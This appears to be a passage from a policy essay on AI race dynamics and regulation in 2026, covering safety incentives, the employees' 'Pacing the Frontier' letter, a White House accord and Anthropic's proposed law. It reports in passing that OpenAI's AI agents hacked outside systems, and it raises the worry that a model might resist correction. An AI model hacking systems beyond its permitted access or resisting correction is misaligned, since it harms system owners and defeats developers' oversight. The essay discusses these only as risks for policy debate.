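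Much of the competition in AI is between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, compete for the same customers and staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This doesn't prove that competition was the reason, but it is the kind of choice one would expect from companies in a race. If officials look only at the race with China, they may overlook the domestic one, which they have far more power to regulate.

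### Whether safety pays for itself

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that safety only slows a team down. Many people in the industry disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026 that "safety is how trust is earned." Hospitals and banks are unlikely to hand important work to a system they consider unreliable, so a careful developer could gain customers and money for more research.

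A small change to the model can include this effect. Suppose trust makes up for half of what a team loses through its precautions. The team's score would then be its skill minus half its safety, which has the same effect as doubling μ. The two bitter rivals who had chosen a safety level of 0.5 would now choose full safety, even with no law requiring it and no change in their hostility.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but competition for scarce researchers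 is a believable reason for companies to copy each other.

The trust argument works best for problems that people can see. A business will soon notice if its chatbot gives customers wrong answers, but it can't easily tell whether the model would resist correction if it had the chance. A developer might therefore get little commercial reward for reducing the worst risk. Published results from independent tests would reveal some of these hidden differences between models, which is another reason for the federal center to resume publishing its reports.

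The Commission's hope that good safety rules will support innovation is similarly limited, because it gives little reason to keep a profitable AI model off the market when testers aren't sure they understand it.

### The dispute over slowing down

In 2026, people in the industry began asking for some of the restraints that the Commission had treated as a drawback. A week after OpenAI revealed the hacking by its agents, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed it (Nolan, 2026), and a slightly later count was 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

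According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter's signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop. Their proposal answers part of the Commission's complaint about the 2023 letter, because a government that had already agreed on when to slow down and how to check that others were doing so would not have to improvise a moratorium in a crisis.

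OpenAI supported the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said AI might someday speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had paused training after the break-in and later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

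In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman agreed within hours. Yet PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He is right that any company can delay its own product, but the companies face the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Each would lose ground by slowing down alone, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down.

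The administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding." Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start."

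Amodei followed with an outline for a law on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or began using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
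- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly stronger model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve future models.
- The law would moderate the pace at which AI advances across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Companies could plan for a delay of known length, unlike the unexpected braking that worried the Commission. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other "key national security risks." Amodei thus places loss of control among the dangers that security officials should handle, much as Schmidt and his co-authors did.

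Amodei also keeps the framing of a race with China. He opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centers, and better security for trained models. In terms of the race model, he wants to protect the American lead and use some of it for safety. He also wants cooperation with China on AI safety, which could keep the controls from raising enmity enough to cancel their benefit. Whether Beijing would accept that combination is very uncertain.

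Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture." He argued that large companies can spread the cost of assessments and audits over a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. This objection is reasonable against rules that cover every model, but weaker against Amodei's outline, which concerns frontier models. Congress could also explicitly exempt small developers.

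But an exemption would leave a gap in biology. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and modify. Many biological design tools fit that description. A rule written for Anthropic would miss those tools, but applying it to everyone might stop useful academic work. A narrower test for dangerous biological abilities, with the government paying for small developers' testing, would address both concerns better.

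Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. Since a proposal can be right even if it benefits its author, this is a reason for public officials to set the pace rather than a reason to dismiss the danger.

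Others think the plan is far too timid. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models for 14 days after training. It also delayed training its next model from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. Häggström says the promise amounts to slowing to 85, and wants to stop the car instead.

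Häggström's argument is hard to answer if developers can't reliably tell when they are close to danger. Two weeks may be enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find a hidden fault, fix it and check the repair. However, a pause in one country would not stop development in the others, and an international pause would need the verification that Hendrycks and colleagues say doesn't exist. The tools requested in July would be useful to both sides, because nobody can enforce a slowdown or a halt without knowing who is still training.

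Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leaders say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects Trump to veto any regulation, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override him. Without a law, the government would rely mainly on the September accord, and the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies comply.
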